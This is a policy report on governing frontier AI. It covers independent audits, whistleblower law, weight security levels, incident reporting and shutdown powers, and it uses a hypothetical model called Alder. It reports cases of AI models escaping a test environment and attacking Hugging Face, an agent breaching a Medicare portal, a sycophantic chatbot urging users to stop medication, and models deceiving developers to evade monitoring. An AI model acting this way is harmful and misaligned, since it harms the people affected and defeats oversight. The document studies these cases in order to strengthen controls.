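The best-known evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on audits of 473 industrial plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the readings to the regulator.

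For two years, about half of the plants followed different rules. The researchers assigned their auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers returned to some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the difference.

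The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in pollution readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. An accurate report was a serious risk for those plants because the regulator could order them to close.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered a great deal. Suppose officials repeat one in five of an auditor's tests, chosen at random. The chance that they repeat at least one of the false ones is:

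chance of a repeat = 1 − 0.8^(number of false results)

An auditor who falsifies ten results has an 89% chance of having at least one of them retested, while one who falsifies two has only a 36% chance. There are far fewer frontier AI companies to audit than factories in Gujarat, so random spot checks would deter falsification less. But with so few companies, a government with enough qualified staff could instead repeat every important test.

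Repeating a test of Alder would also be harder than measuring smoke. The Gujarat auditors used established instruments and compared the readings with a legal limit. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model might deceive its developer, so two honest teams could reach different results. Few organisations can do this work. METR is already evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a random draw might often pick an auditor that had already worked for the same developer. The factories also changed their behaviour under a regulator that could shut them down. SB 53 doesn't give California that power over AI models.

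The experiment still supports separating an auditor's income from the wishes of the company it audits. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in Congress, has proposed that the government assign evaluators to developers, and the planned SAFE AI Act would do something similar. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that evaluators be funded by the government or a shared fund so that they don't depend on any one developer. Under a shared fund, Alder's developer would pay a fee set in advance, whether or not the auditor criticised it.

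If the government assigns auditors, officials could send a hostile one to a developer they wanted to punish, or a friendly one to a company they favoured. A random draw from a published list of qualified auditors would make both harder. The list could exclude anyone with a recent financial tie to the developer, if enough qualified auditors remained.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An auditor can ask the wrong questions, or leave before the problem begins. Employees are there every day and may know, for example, that a manager overruled a safety team the night before a release. But employees who speak out risk their jobs, and sometimes valuable shares in the company.

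SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

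If Alder's developer fires an engineer after such a report, the engineer can sue. Once the engineer shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof helps the engineer, because the company holds most of the records about the decision.

The protection leaves many people out. A salesperson who saw evidence that Alder had escaped its controls would probably not qualify under SB 53. An earlier version also protected contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law covers only employees. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic are not its employees, so the law's rules against retaliation don't appear to protect them either.

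AB 1405 fills only part of this gap. It will protect an audit firm's employee who tells the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that the firm has broken the auditing rules. It doesn't offer the same protection to an employee who reveals that Alder's developer has hidden a dangerous incident, if the audit firm has done nothing wrong. California could close the gap by letting auditors' staff report serious dangers to a named public official without breaching their confidentiality agreements.

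The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would provide wider protection. It would cover contractors as well as employees, whatever their role, and protect reports of illegal conduct, of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. The last category matters because a developer can create a serious danger without breaking any existing law. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long to decide, go to a federal court. The remedies would include getting the job back and twice the lost pay. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no comparable provision.

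### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, less than a month after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

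The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged the remaining staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

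The public evidence can't settle who is right. A company has good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, especially secrets that could help someone steal a model. It could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext to remove employees who gave an evaluator unwelcome information. An outside investigator would need to see what the researchers shared, what OpenAI's rules allowed at the time and how the company treated other employees who did the same.

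SB 53 might not protect an employee in this position, even if the information revealed a catastrophic risk, because its protections do not cover reports to outside evaluators. An engineer who warned the attorney general about Alder would have a stronger legal claim than one who gave the same warning to METR, even if METR was on site to look for that very problem. Legislators could add approved auditors to the list of protected recipients. Companies could do much the same now by putting in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish them for it. Without such a promise, employees may tell evaluators only what they know will not harm their careers.

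## Security requirements for the whole AI system

Evaluators who work inside a developer can examine its security practices as well as its models. They can find out who can copy the weights, where the company runs its most dangerous tests and whether anyone checks the alarms. These practices affect how much harm an attack or a mistake can do.

Alder could pass every safety test and still be misused. A thief who copies its weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. An administrator at the benefits office may give an Alder agent a password that opens every claimant's file when the agent needs only one file, so anyone who tricks the agent can reach them all.

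### The parts of the system

The stored weights are probably the most valuable target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that they contain the results of a developer's spending on data, computing and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Someone who stole the weights would avoid most of the cost of developing the model and escape the developer's monitoring. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping few copies, encrypting them and giving staff tools that use the weights without revealing them.

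The size of the weights helps the defenders. If Alder has 1 trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes, the weights fill 2 terabytes. Suppose a device physically limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second. Copying the weights would then take:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

The same connection could carry more than 150 answers of 1,000 words every second, so the limit would slow a thief much more than ordinary users. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit of this kind because it works even if other safeguards fail. However, a developer that trains one model at several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives.

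A limit on data does little to protect research ideas, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation. Kornbluh notes that prosecutors have accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends dividing sensitive knowledge so that few people have all of it. Developers can also require two people to approve critical operations and check the backgrounds of staff with the most access.

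Test environments need strong isolation because developers use them to study dangerous abilities. A model that practises hacking should be able to attack a dummy target but never a real one, even if it tries to escape. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's networks.

Once a model is in use, permissions can also limit the harm it does. The benefits office could let its Alder agent open one claimant's file at a time, only while it handles that claim, and have a person approve anything the agent can't undo. Monitoring catches some of the harmful actions that permissions allow, as long as the agent can't switch it off and somebody has time to respond. If the office's agents take a million actions a day and the software flags one in a thousand, staff have 1,000 alerts to read each day. Ten people would get 100 each and might start to approve them without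 looking.

The remaining parts belong to other organisations. A developer buys chips, software and training data, any of which could arrive with a hidden fault. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers inspect hardware and quarantine outside data until software and people have checked it, but they admit that nobody can reliably detect data designed by a skilled attacker. The office's agent may also connect to email, payment systems and a cloud provider. These connections make the agent useful but also let a fault in one organisation spread to another.

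### When safeguards fail together

Suppose Alder's developer has four safeguards against theft: restricted permissions, an isolated network, monitoring and the limit on outgoing data. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all four fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 = 0.01%

That is one attack in 10,000. But suppose all four depend on the same administrator account, and there is a 1% chance that a fault in it disables everything. The chance of total failure becomes:

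0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101 ≈ 1%

The shared fault makes total failure about 100 times more likely. An inspector who checked each safeguard separately would correctly find that it works 90% of the time, but would badly underestimate the risk of theft.

The developer could also spend its money on the wrong fix. Halving every safeguard's failure rate to 5% would leave the total at about 1%, because the shared fault would remain. Halving the chance of the shared fault would cut the total to about 0.5%, even if each of the four safeguards still had a 10% failure rate.

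Testing alone can't establish how safe the whole system is. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails no more than 10% of the time, testers need 29 trials in a row without a failure. For a failure rate of 0.01%, they need about 30,000. Nobody will stage that many realistic attacks on a data centre, so a claim of very low risk depends on an argument that the safeguards are independent. To check that argument, a regulator would have to ask who supplies each safeguard, who runs it and what else it relies on.

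Thiergart and colleagues address one kind of shared fault by requiring two encryption devices, from different suppliers, on links between sites. A flaw in one product should then leave the other working. The same employee could still set up both devices incorrectly, so using different suppliers doesn't guarantee that the devices will fail independently.

Faults can also arise when organisations rely on each other for safeguards that neither provides. The benefits office may assume that Alder's developer watches for unusual activity, while the developer assumes that the office has restricted its agents. Each could pass its own inspection even though claimants would have neither protection.

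### RAND's five levels

In 2024 policymakers had no common way to describe how secure an AI developer was. RAND interviewed 32 experts and estimated how easily five classes of attacker could use each known method of stealing model weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that RAND identified 38 methods. RAND then set a security level to match each class of attacker.

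| Level | Attacker the safeguards should probably stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state | $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND's security levels cover little besides protection against theft of a model's weights. RAND left out misuse through ordinary access and attacks that alter or disable a model. A developer could therefore reach SL4 and still sell a benefits office an agent that deletes the office's records.

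Companies and researchers soon began using the scale. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. That July, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company had reached SL3. It proposed that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights, with stricter written standards to follow as models become more capable.

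The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has since worked on the top security level. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its first draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published a year later. The draft turns RAND's description into specific requirements, such as a network with no outside connections and a separate, more tightly controlled area for the weights. It focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare, so that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could be ready to switch to SL5 within six months.

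The draft also covers more than RAND did in 2024. Its requirements are meant to protect research and training data, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It treats a model that works against its developer as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against the most capable states.

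In a July 2026 RAND publication, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five similar security levels for research ideas and 44 methods of attack. They leave organisations to decide which ideas deserve protection, because each organisation has to weigh an idea's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

One weakness of any such scale is that attackers improve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to give more power to attackers with fewer resources. If Alder lets a criminal gang do what only a state could do before, safeguards that met SL3 last year may no longer meet it, even with no change by the developer, so a certificate would need an expiry date.

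### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. It doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards must stop, so a developer could aim to stop only amateurs and still comply, as long as it described that aim honestly and did what it described.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign a code of practice that explains this requirement, which helps them show that they comply. Each signatory sets a "security goal" specifying which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers not working for a state. The code lists measures for weights, staff, networks and the interfaces through which people use a model, and covers models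 that might try to copy themselves. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The code covers more of the system than SB 53 does, but the developer still decides whether to defend against states.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a clause on protecting model weights much like California's. The important difference is that the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary would have to set a minimum standard for these protections. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow", but it would allow a rule requiring, for example, that every large developer's safeguards stop criminal syndicates.

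A system can become more dangerous while the model stays the same, so the bill would also require developers to report some later changes. A developer would have to publish a new report if it added a feature, let customers retrain the model or released its weights, and the change was significant enough to need a new risk assessment. Connecting Alder to email could qualify, but if the benefits office made the connection itself, the duty wouldn't apply, because it falls on developers.

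American standards work is more detailed but mostly voluntary. NIST publishes a large catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53, which is mandatory for federal agencies and optional for companies. In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of the catalogue for AI systems, including agents. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an addition to the same catalogue, so that organisations already following it can see what SL5 would add. The Office of Senator Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* describes a bill that would have the National Security Agency write further guidance.

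| | What it covers | Who chooses the level of protection | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unreleased weights | The developer | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Weights, staff, networks, interfaces | The developer, within limits | Only on signatories, but the Act binds all |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Nonpublic weights | The Commerce Department sets a minimum | If Congress passes it |
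| SP 800-53 | An organisation's computer systems in general | The organisation, from a catalogue | Only through a contract or another law |
| SL5 draft | Weights, research, sites, staff, suppliers | The draft's authors | No |

### The security parts of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's June 2026 order mainly protects other people's computers from attackers who use AI. It includes the voluntary review of new models, and it gave agencies 30 days to prioritise defending military and intelligence systems and to issue binding instructions for civilian ones. The order also aims to get security tools, and in some cases access to the most capable models, to states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations seldom have large security teams, so the help could matter more to them than to a big bank.

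The Treasury leads a new *cybersecurity clearinghouse*, which AI companies and operators of essential services can join voluntarily. According to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, the clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which repairs to make and distribute first. Suppose Alder reports 500 possible flaws in software that hospitals use, 50 of them are real, and the software's maker can repair ten a week. Repairing all 50 would take five weeks, and the clearinghouse could make sure that the flaws most likely to shut down a hospital are repaired in the first week.

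The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the order doesn't settle how the clearinghouse will work, who will take part or what participants will have to do. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

A list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a spy. The National Security Agency, which advises the Treasury on the clearinghouse, sometimes uses such flaws to collect foreign intelligence. Congress could set a deadline for officials to tell a software maker about a flaw, and require a yearly count of how often they miss it. Voters could then judge whether the clearinghouse was putting repairs first.

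The order doesn't require developers to protect their own weights. Three days after signing it, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could mean shared information, joint testing and technical support, which would help developers without placing new obligations on them.

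### Containment rules

The attack on Hugging Face led some legislators to look for a firmer rule. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants the bill to include "explicit containment prescription guidelines", Kelley reported in August 2026. *Containment* means keeping a model inside the computers where its developer intends it to run. The bill currently relies on auditors and outside assessors to make sure companies contain their models. At the time of Kelley's report, Subramanyam had not published any wording and was asking for advice on how to turn voluntary practices into law.

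A containment rule could specify results and leave the methods open. For example, it could require a developer to show that a model under test has no route to outside networks, that an independent team has looked for one, and that staff can cut the power to the test without the model's cooperation. If the law named a particular kind of software barrier, developers might have to keep using it after engineers had found a better one.

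King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, makes a similar case for the existing bill. He likes that it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law and leaves the judgement to licensed assessors. This makes the law flexible, but without a common minimum, one assessor might accept a test environment that another would reject. A short list of required results would make their judgements more consistent.

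### Senator Kelly's hazard levels

Senator Mark Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes levels of danger with matching safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies that write them would test them against real incidents.

The plan is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. RAND's scale instead ranks safeguards by which attackers they can stop. A law would have to connect the plan's system to RAND's scale. It might require SL2 for a model that can write ordinary malicious software, and SL4 for one that can help a trained biologist make a pandemic virus.

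Biosafety rules also depend on what people do with a germ. A laboratory can follow lighter rules when it tests a patient's blood for a virus than when it grows large amounts of the same virus. AI levels could work similarly. Alder might need fewer safeguards when it answers questions about benefits than when it controls laboratory equipment. It might also need more safeguards when its developer runs a version that never refuses.

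Independent federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards during development. Kelly would limit them to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. A statute would need to define those limits precisely, given how the administration treated Anthropic in 2026.

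The six-month deadline for publishing the levels looks optimistic. After nine months of workshops and research, the SL5 Task Force produced a first draft that covers one security level and leaves major questions open. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that OpenAI's proposed framework compressed years of work into single sentences, and much of that criticism applies here.

A deadline is still useful if missing it has consequences. Kornbluh suggests default rules that take effect if the agencies are late, as Congress once wrote for hazardous waste. The default could be SL3 for every model above the law's computing threshold. That would be too strict for some models and too weak for others, so both companies and safety groups would have a reason to press the agencies to finish their own rules.

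### What voters can decide and what engineers can

Legislators can decide how much risk the public should bear without understanding encryption. They could require safeguards that would probably stop criminals and insiders from stealing a model like Alder, and accept some risk from foreign states until developers can build better facilities. Engineers would then choose the safeguards, test them and report how well they worked.

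The burden of security is also partly a political question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protection against the most capable states could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Engineers can estimate how much these measures would reduce the risk, but legislators should decide how far an employer may look into a researcher's private life and whether taxpayers should help pay to guard a company's property. If a theft would mainly endanger the public, there is a case for public money, but the company also benefits and should probably pay most of the bill.

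Someone also has to show whether the safeguards are good enough, often with incomplete evidence. Under SB 53, the state has to prove that a developer broke its own framework. Kornbluh would put the burden of proof on the company, as the law does for new drugs. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. The coalition also wanted mandatory independent audits.

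It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers because they hold most of the evidence. But if a law required Alder's developer to prove that the chance of theft was below 0.01%, no realistic number of tests would be enough. Legislators should therefore also decide what evidence a company must provide. They could ask for a simulated attack by an independent team every six months, and a written analysis of any fault that could disable several safeguards at once.

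The two kinds of decision still affect each other. If engineers report that SL4 would take four years to build, legislators have to choose between a lower standard and a four-year wait for the models that need SL4. They can choose sensibly only if the engineers give an honest estimate, and a developer's own engineers might have reasons to exaggerate it. A second estimate from engineers with no stake in the company would help.

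### Proving security without publishing weaknesses

A developer can show that its system is secure without revealing the system's design to attackers. Suppose the law requires SL3 for Alder. A public summary could state which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, who tested them and when, whether they passed, and how many serious faults remained unrepaired after the deadline. A confidential annex would give the regulator the network plans and full test results. Reviewers with security clearances would then visit the site to check that the annex describes the system the company actually uses.

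Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear plants and sends Congress a yearly report, with a public version that leaves out details an attacker could use.

The FRONTIER Act already contains many of the necessary provisions. An auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff, but the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site and forbid copying or note-taking. The public would get a summary and a redacted report, with a reason for each type of redaction. Assessors of the largest developers would send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes first. The assessors would also have to disclose any important limit on what they saw.

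The bill is less clear about who gets the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions. State attorneys general would receive the redacted version, even though they could sue over the same violations. Congress should fix this, because officials can't judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing what it covers.

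When proof is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewers. Two teams could examine the most important safeguards separately, and the summary could state whether they agreed. Much of the secrecy could also be temporary. A description of a fault is dangerous while the fault exists, but it is usually much less dangerous a year after the repair, and other developers could then learn from it.

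### Secrecy, small companies and open models

Officials and developers can use security as an excuse to hide information that would merely embarrass them. A useful test is whether publishing the information would help someone attack the system. A map of Alder's network would help an attacker, but the rules of the government's review of new models, which the White House refused to publish, probably would not.

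Too much secrecy can also weaken security. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators warned that a "black-box" government process could make customers see American models as unreliable and turn to Chinese ones. The senators also described a model whose refusals made it hard to use for investigating and responding to cyberattacks. If developers can't find out what officials expect, they may make their models refuse too much, and the people who defend hospitals and power grids would lose a useful tool.

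Strict standards could also keep smaller companies out, because isolated buildings and intensive vetting cost far more than writing a public framework. Hazard levels would help, because a small company whose models aren't dangerous would need only basic protection. An exemption for small companies with dangerous models would be hard to justify, because thieves could target a company of any size. Such companies could rent space in a secure data centre and share the cost. But a single fault there could expose every developer using it, so the government would need to inspect it especially carefully.

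RAND saw no value in guarding particular copies of a model once anyone can download it, and the security clauses in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't apply to published weights. A law based on hazard levels might still restrict publication without mentioning open models. If Alder reached a level that required SL4, its developer would have to keep the weights from foreign states, so it couldn't publish them.

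That ban may well be right for a model that could help kill thousands of people. But if a model is only slightly more useful to criminals than those already online, the ban would take a tool away from universities and small businesses while protecting very few people. The EU's code avoids part of this problem by exempting a model from its security measures if a more capable one is already available to download. American legislators could adopt a similar exemption and vote separately on which models nobody may publish, so that agencies don't make that decision through a table of safeguards.

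## Incident reports and emergency shutdown

When security measures fail, somebody has to detect the incident and report it in time for others to limit the harm. Investigators have to find the cause, and officials may order a repair or, in the worst cases, a shutdown. The public should then learn what happened and whether the response was justified.

### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test. Its models had escaped the test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 23 July, days after the announcement, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a power to shut such models down (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible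 for attacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

The other incident, which stayed hidden for longer, began in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

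The breach happened in June and the government heard about it in September, so at least 63 days passed (June 30 to September 1). The delay alone doesn't show whether OpenAI discovered the breach late or knew about it and kept quiet. Better monitoring would fix late discovery, while a legal deadline for reporting would help if the company knew and said nothing.

### What developers must report, and how fast

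Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident". The California Legislature included four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies model weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
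- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

This definition leaves out some of the most useful warnings. If a spy copies Alder's weights, SB 53 doesn't require a report of the theft until somebody gets hurt, and by then officials have lost time they could have used to prepare.

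The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify either. It would count if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk, but breaking into another company's network isn't enough by itself. If an Alder agent at the benefits office copied claimants' medical files to an outside server, the developer would have to report it only if the leak led to one of the listed harms.

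| | What developers report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same incidents | New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
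| California's November 2026 proposal | A wider range of incidents | Government agencies | 48 hours |

SB 53 sets a shorter reporting deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The European definition is broader. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that sign the code of practice have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting in stages is sensible because it lets a company warn officials before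 it understands the cause.

In Congress, the planned SAFE AI Act would require incident reports too. A proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act would extend reporting to deception by models and to critical infrastructure, and add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. These penalties would encourage companies to report if they applied to hiding a near miss, but discourage it if they applied to the near miss itself. Aviation regulators address this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA.

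A shorter reporting deadline helps only after somebody has noticed the incident. Suppose an Alder agent breaks into a hospital's network on 1 June, the developer notices on 20 June, and both laws cover the incident. The report is due in New York on 23 June and in California on 5 July. California's proposed 48-hour limit would move its deadline to 22 June, cutting the time between the break-in and the deadline from 34 days to 21. Slow detection would still account for 19 of those 21 days.

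California would also need to ask for better reports. Its form must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but SB 53 doesn't require the date of discovery. Officials therefore might not be able to tell whether a company met the deadline. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to carry out laws like SB 53, concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

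### Complaints that reveal a shared fault

Incident laws are designed for dramatic events, so they can miss a fault that does a little harm to each of thousands of people, none of whom knows about the others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding such faults through a standing system for complaints about a particular AI product.

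Anyone affected by the product could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports over time, look for patterns, and act when a pattern met some condition, such as an unusually high rate of complaints from one group. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a government agency or nonprofit.

OpenAI received this kind of warning by accident in April 2025. After it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, users complained online that the chatbot endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone and examples were funny or alarming enough to share. Reports of a fault that affects a small group may never spread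 this way.

Suppose 100 benefits offices use Alder, and each handles 10,000 claims, including 200 from people with a particular disability. About 1% of claimants usually complain, so each office expects two complaints from this group. If Alder often misjudges their claims, the average might rise to 3.2. No single office would notice, because the number normally varies by about 1.4. Across all the offices, however:

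expected complaints = 100 × 2 = 200

actual complaints = 100 × 3.2 = 320

The combined number normally varies by only about 14, so an excess of 120 would be very hard to explain by chance. An investigator would then have good reason to examine how Alder handles these claims.

The pattern wouldn't prove that Alder was at fault. A disability charity might have encouraged its members to complain, or the offices might have changed their forms. American health officials face the same difficulty with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports of possible side effects. They compare the frequency of a reported problem with its usual rate, then investigate before drawing conclusions. Many people also won't report a problem, especially if they don't know that an AI system handled their case.

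Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems, which makes it hard to work out how often one product fails. Dai and colleagues propose a public reporting system and know of none like it in mainstream use for AI.

SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only the developers' reports and "may" review the public's. Dai and colleagues see public reports as a missing part of democratic AI, because people could describe problems they had experienced instead of predicting them before release. But a complaint can't change a system by itself, so its influence depends on what others must do in response. A complaints system for benefits claimants, for example, would be more useful if its administrator had to publish significant patterns and the benefits office had to answer them.

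### From investigation to corrective order

After a report, investigators need to know what the model did, what its permissions allowed and who saw the warnings. SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but, unlike the EU's law, gives it no specific power to demand a developer's records. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may uncover evidence, but this could take years, and a company facing damages has a strong incentive to resist disclosure.

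The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can't punish anyone, and its conclusions can't be used as evidence in lawsuits over damages, so witnesses have less to fear. The board publishes its findings, and the Department of Transportation has 90 days to respond to the recommendations it receives. An AI board could work in much the same way if the law required developers to preserve their logs. Prosecutors could still investigate separately, so a developer wouldn't escape punishment by cooperating with the board.

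Most incidents call for a narrow correction. If an Alder agent leaks files from the benefits office, officials could order the office to block the agent's outside connections while people keep using Alder for other work. They could also have the developer restore an earlier version. A shutdown makes sense when a narrower measure would fail or take too long, or when nobody yet understands the fault and the possible harm is very large.

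### The proposed shutdown powers

SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill that developers would only have to disclose their plans for doing so. Governor Newsom's administration now recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut them down.

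California and members of Congress have proposed several powers to order a shutdown. None had become law by late November 2026.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What the order could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendation | An emergency, when a company refuses to contain its system | State officials | Shut down the model immediately |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "loss-of-control scenario" | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slow or shut down the system |
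| SAFE AI Act, in outline | A "serious and immediate danger" | The federal government | Stop the dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An emergency involving catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend the model |

The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical means to obey an order.

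A developer could normally challenge a federal order under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on reviewing agency decisions, unless Congress ruled this out. The developer could challenge a California order in state court. These routes might be too slow without a special deadline.

The triggers also need work. Rozen describes a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. Many ordinary software errors could fit that description, so it is important that the bill also requires the system to be capable of causing catastrophic harm. The definition might also miss a model that teaches a terrorist to make a pathogen, since the terrorist would carry out the risky action.

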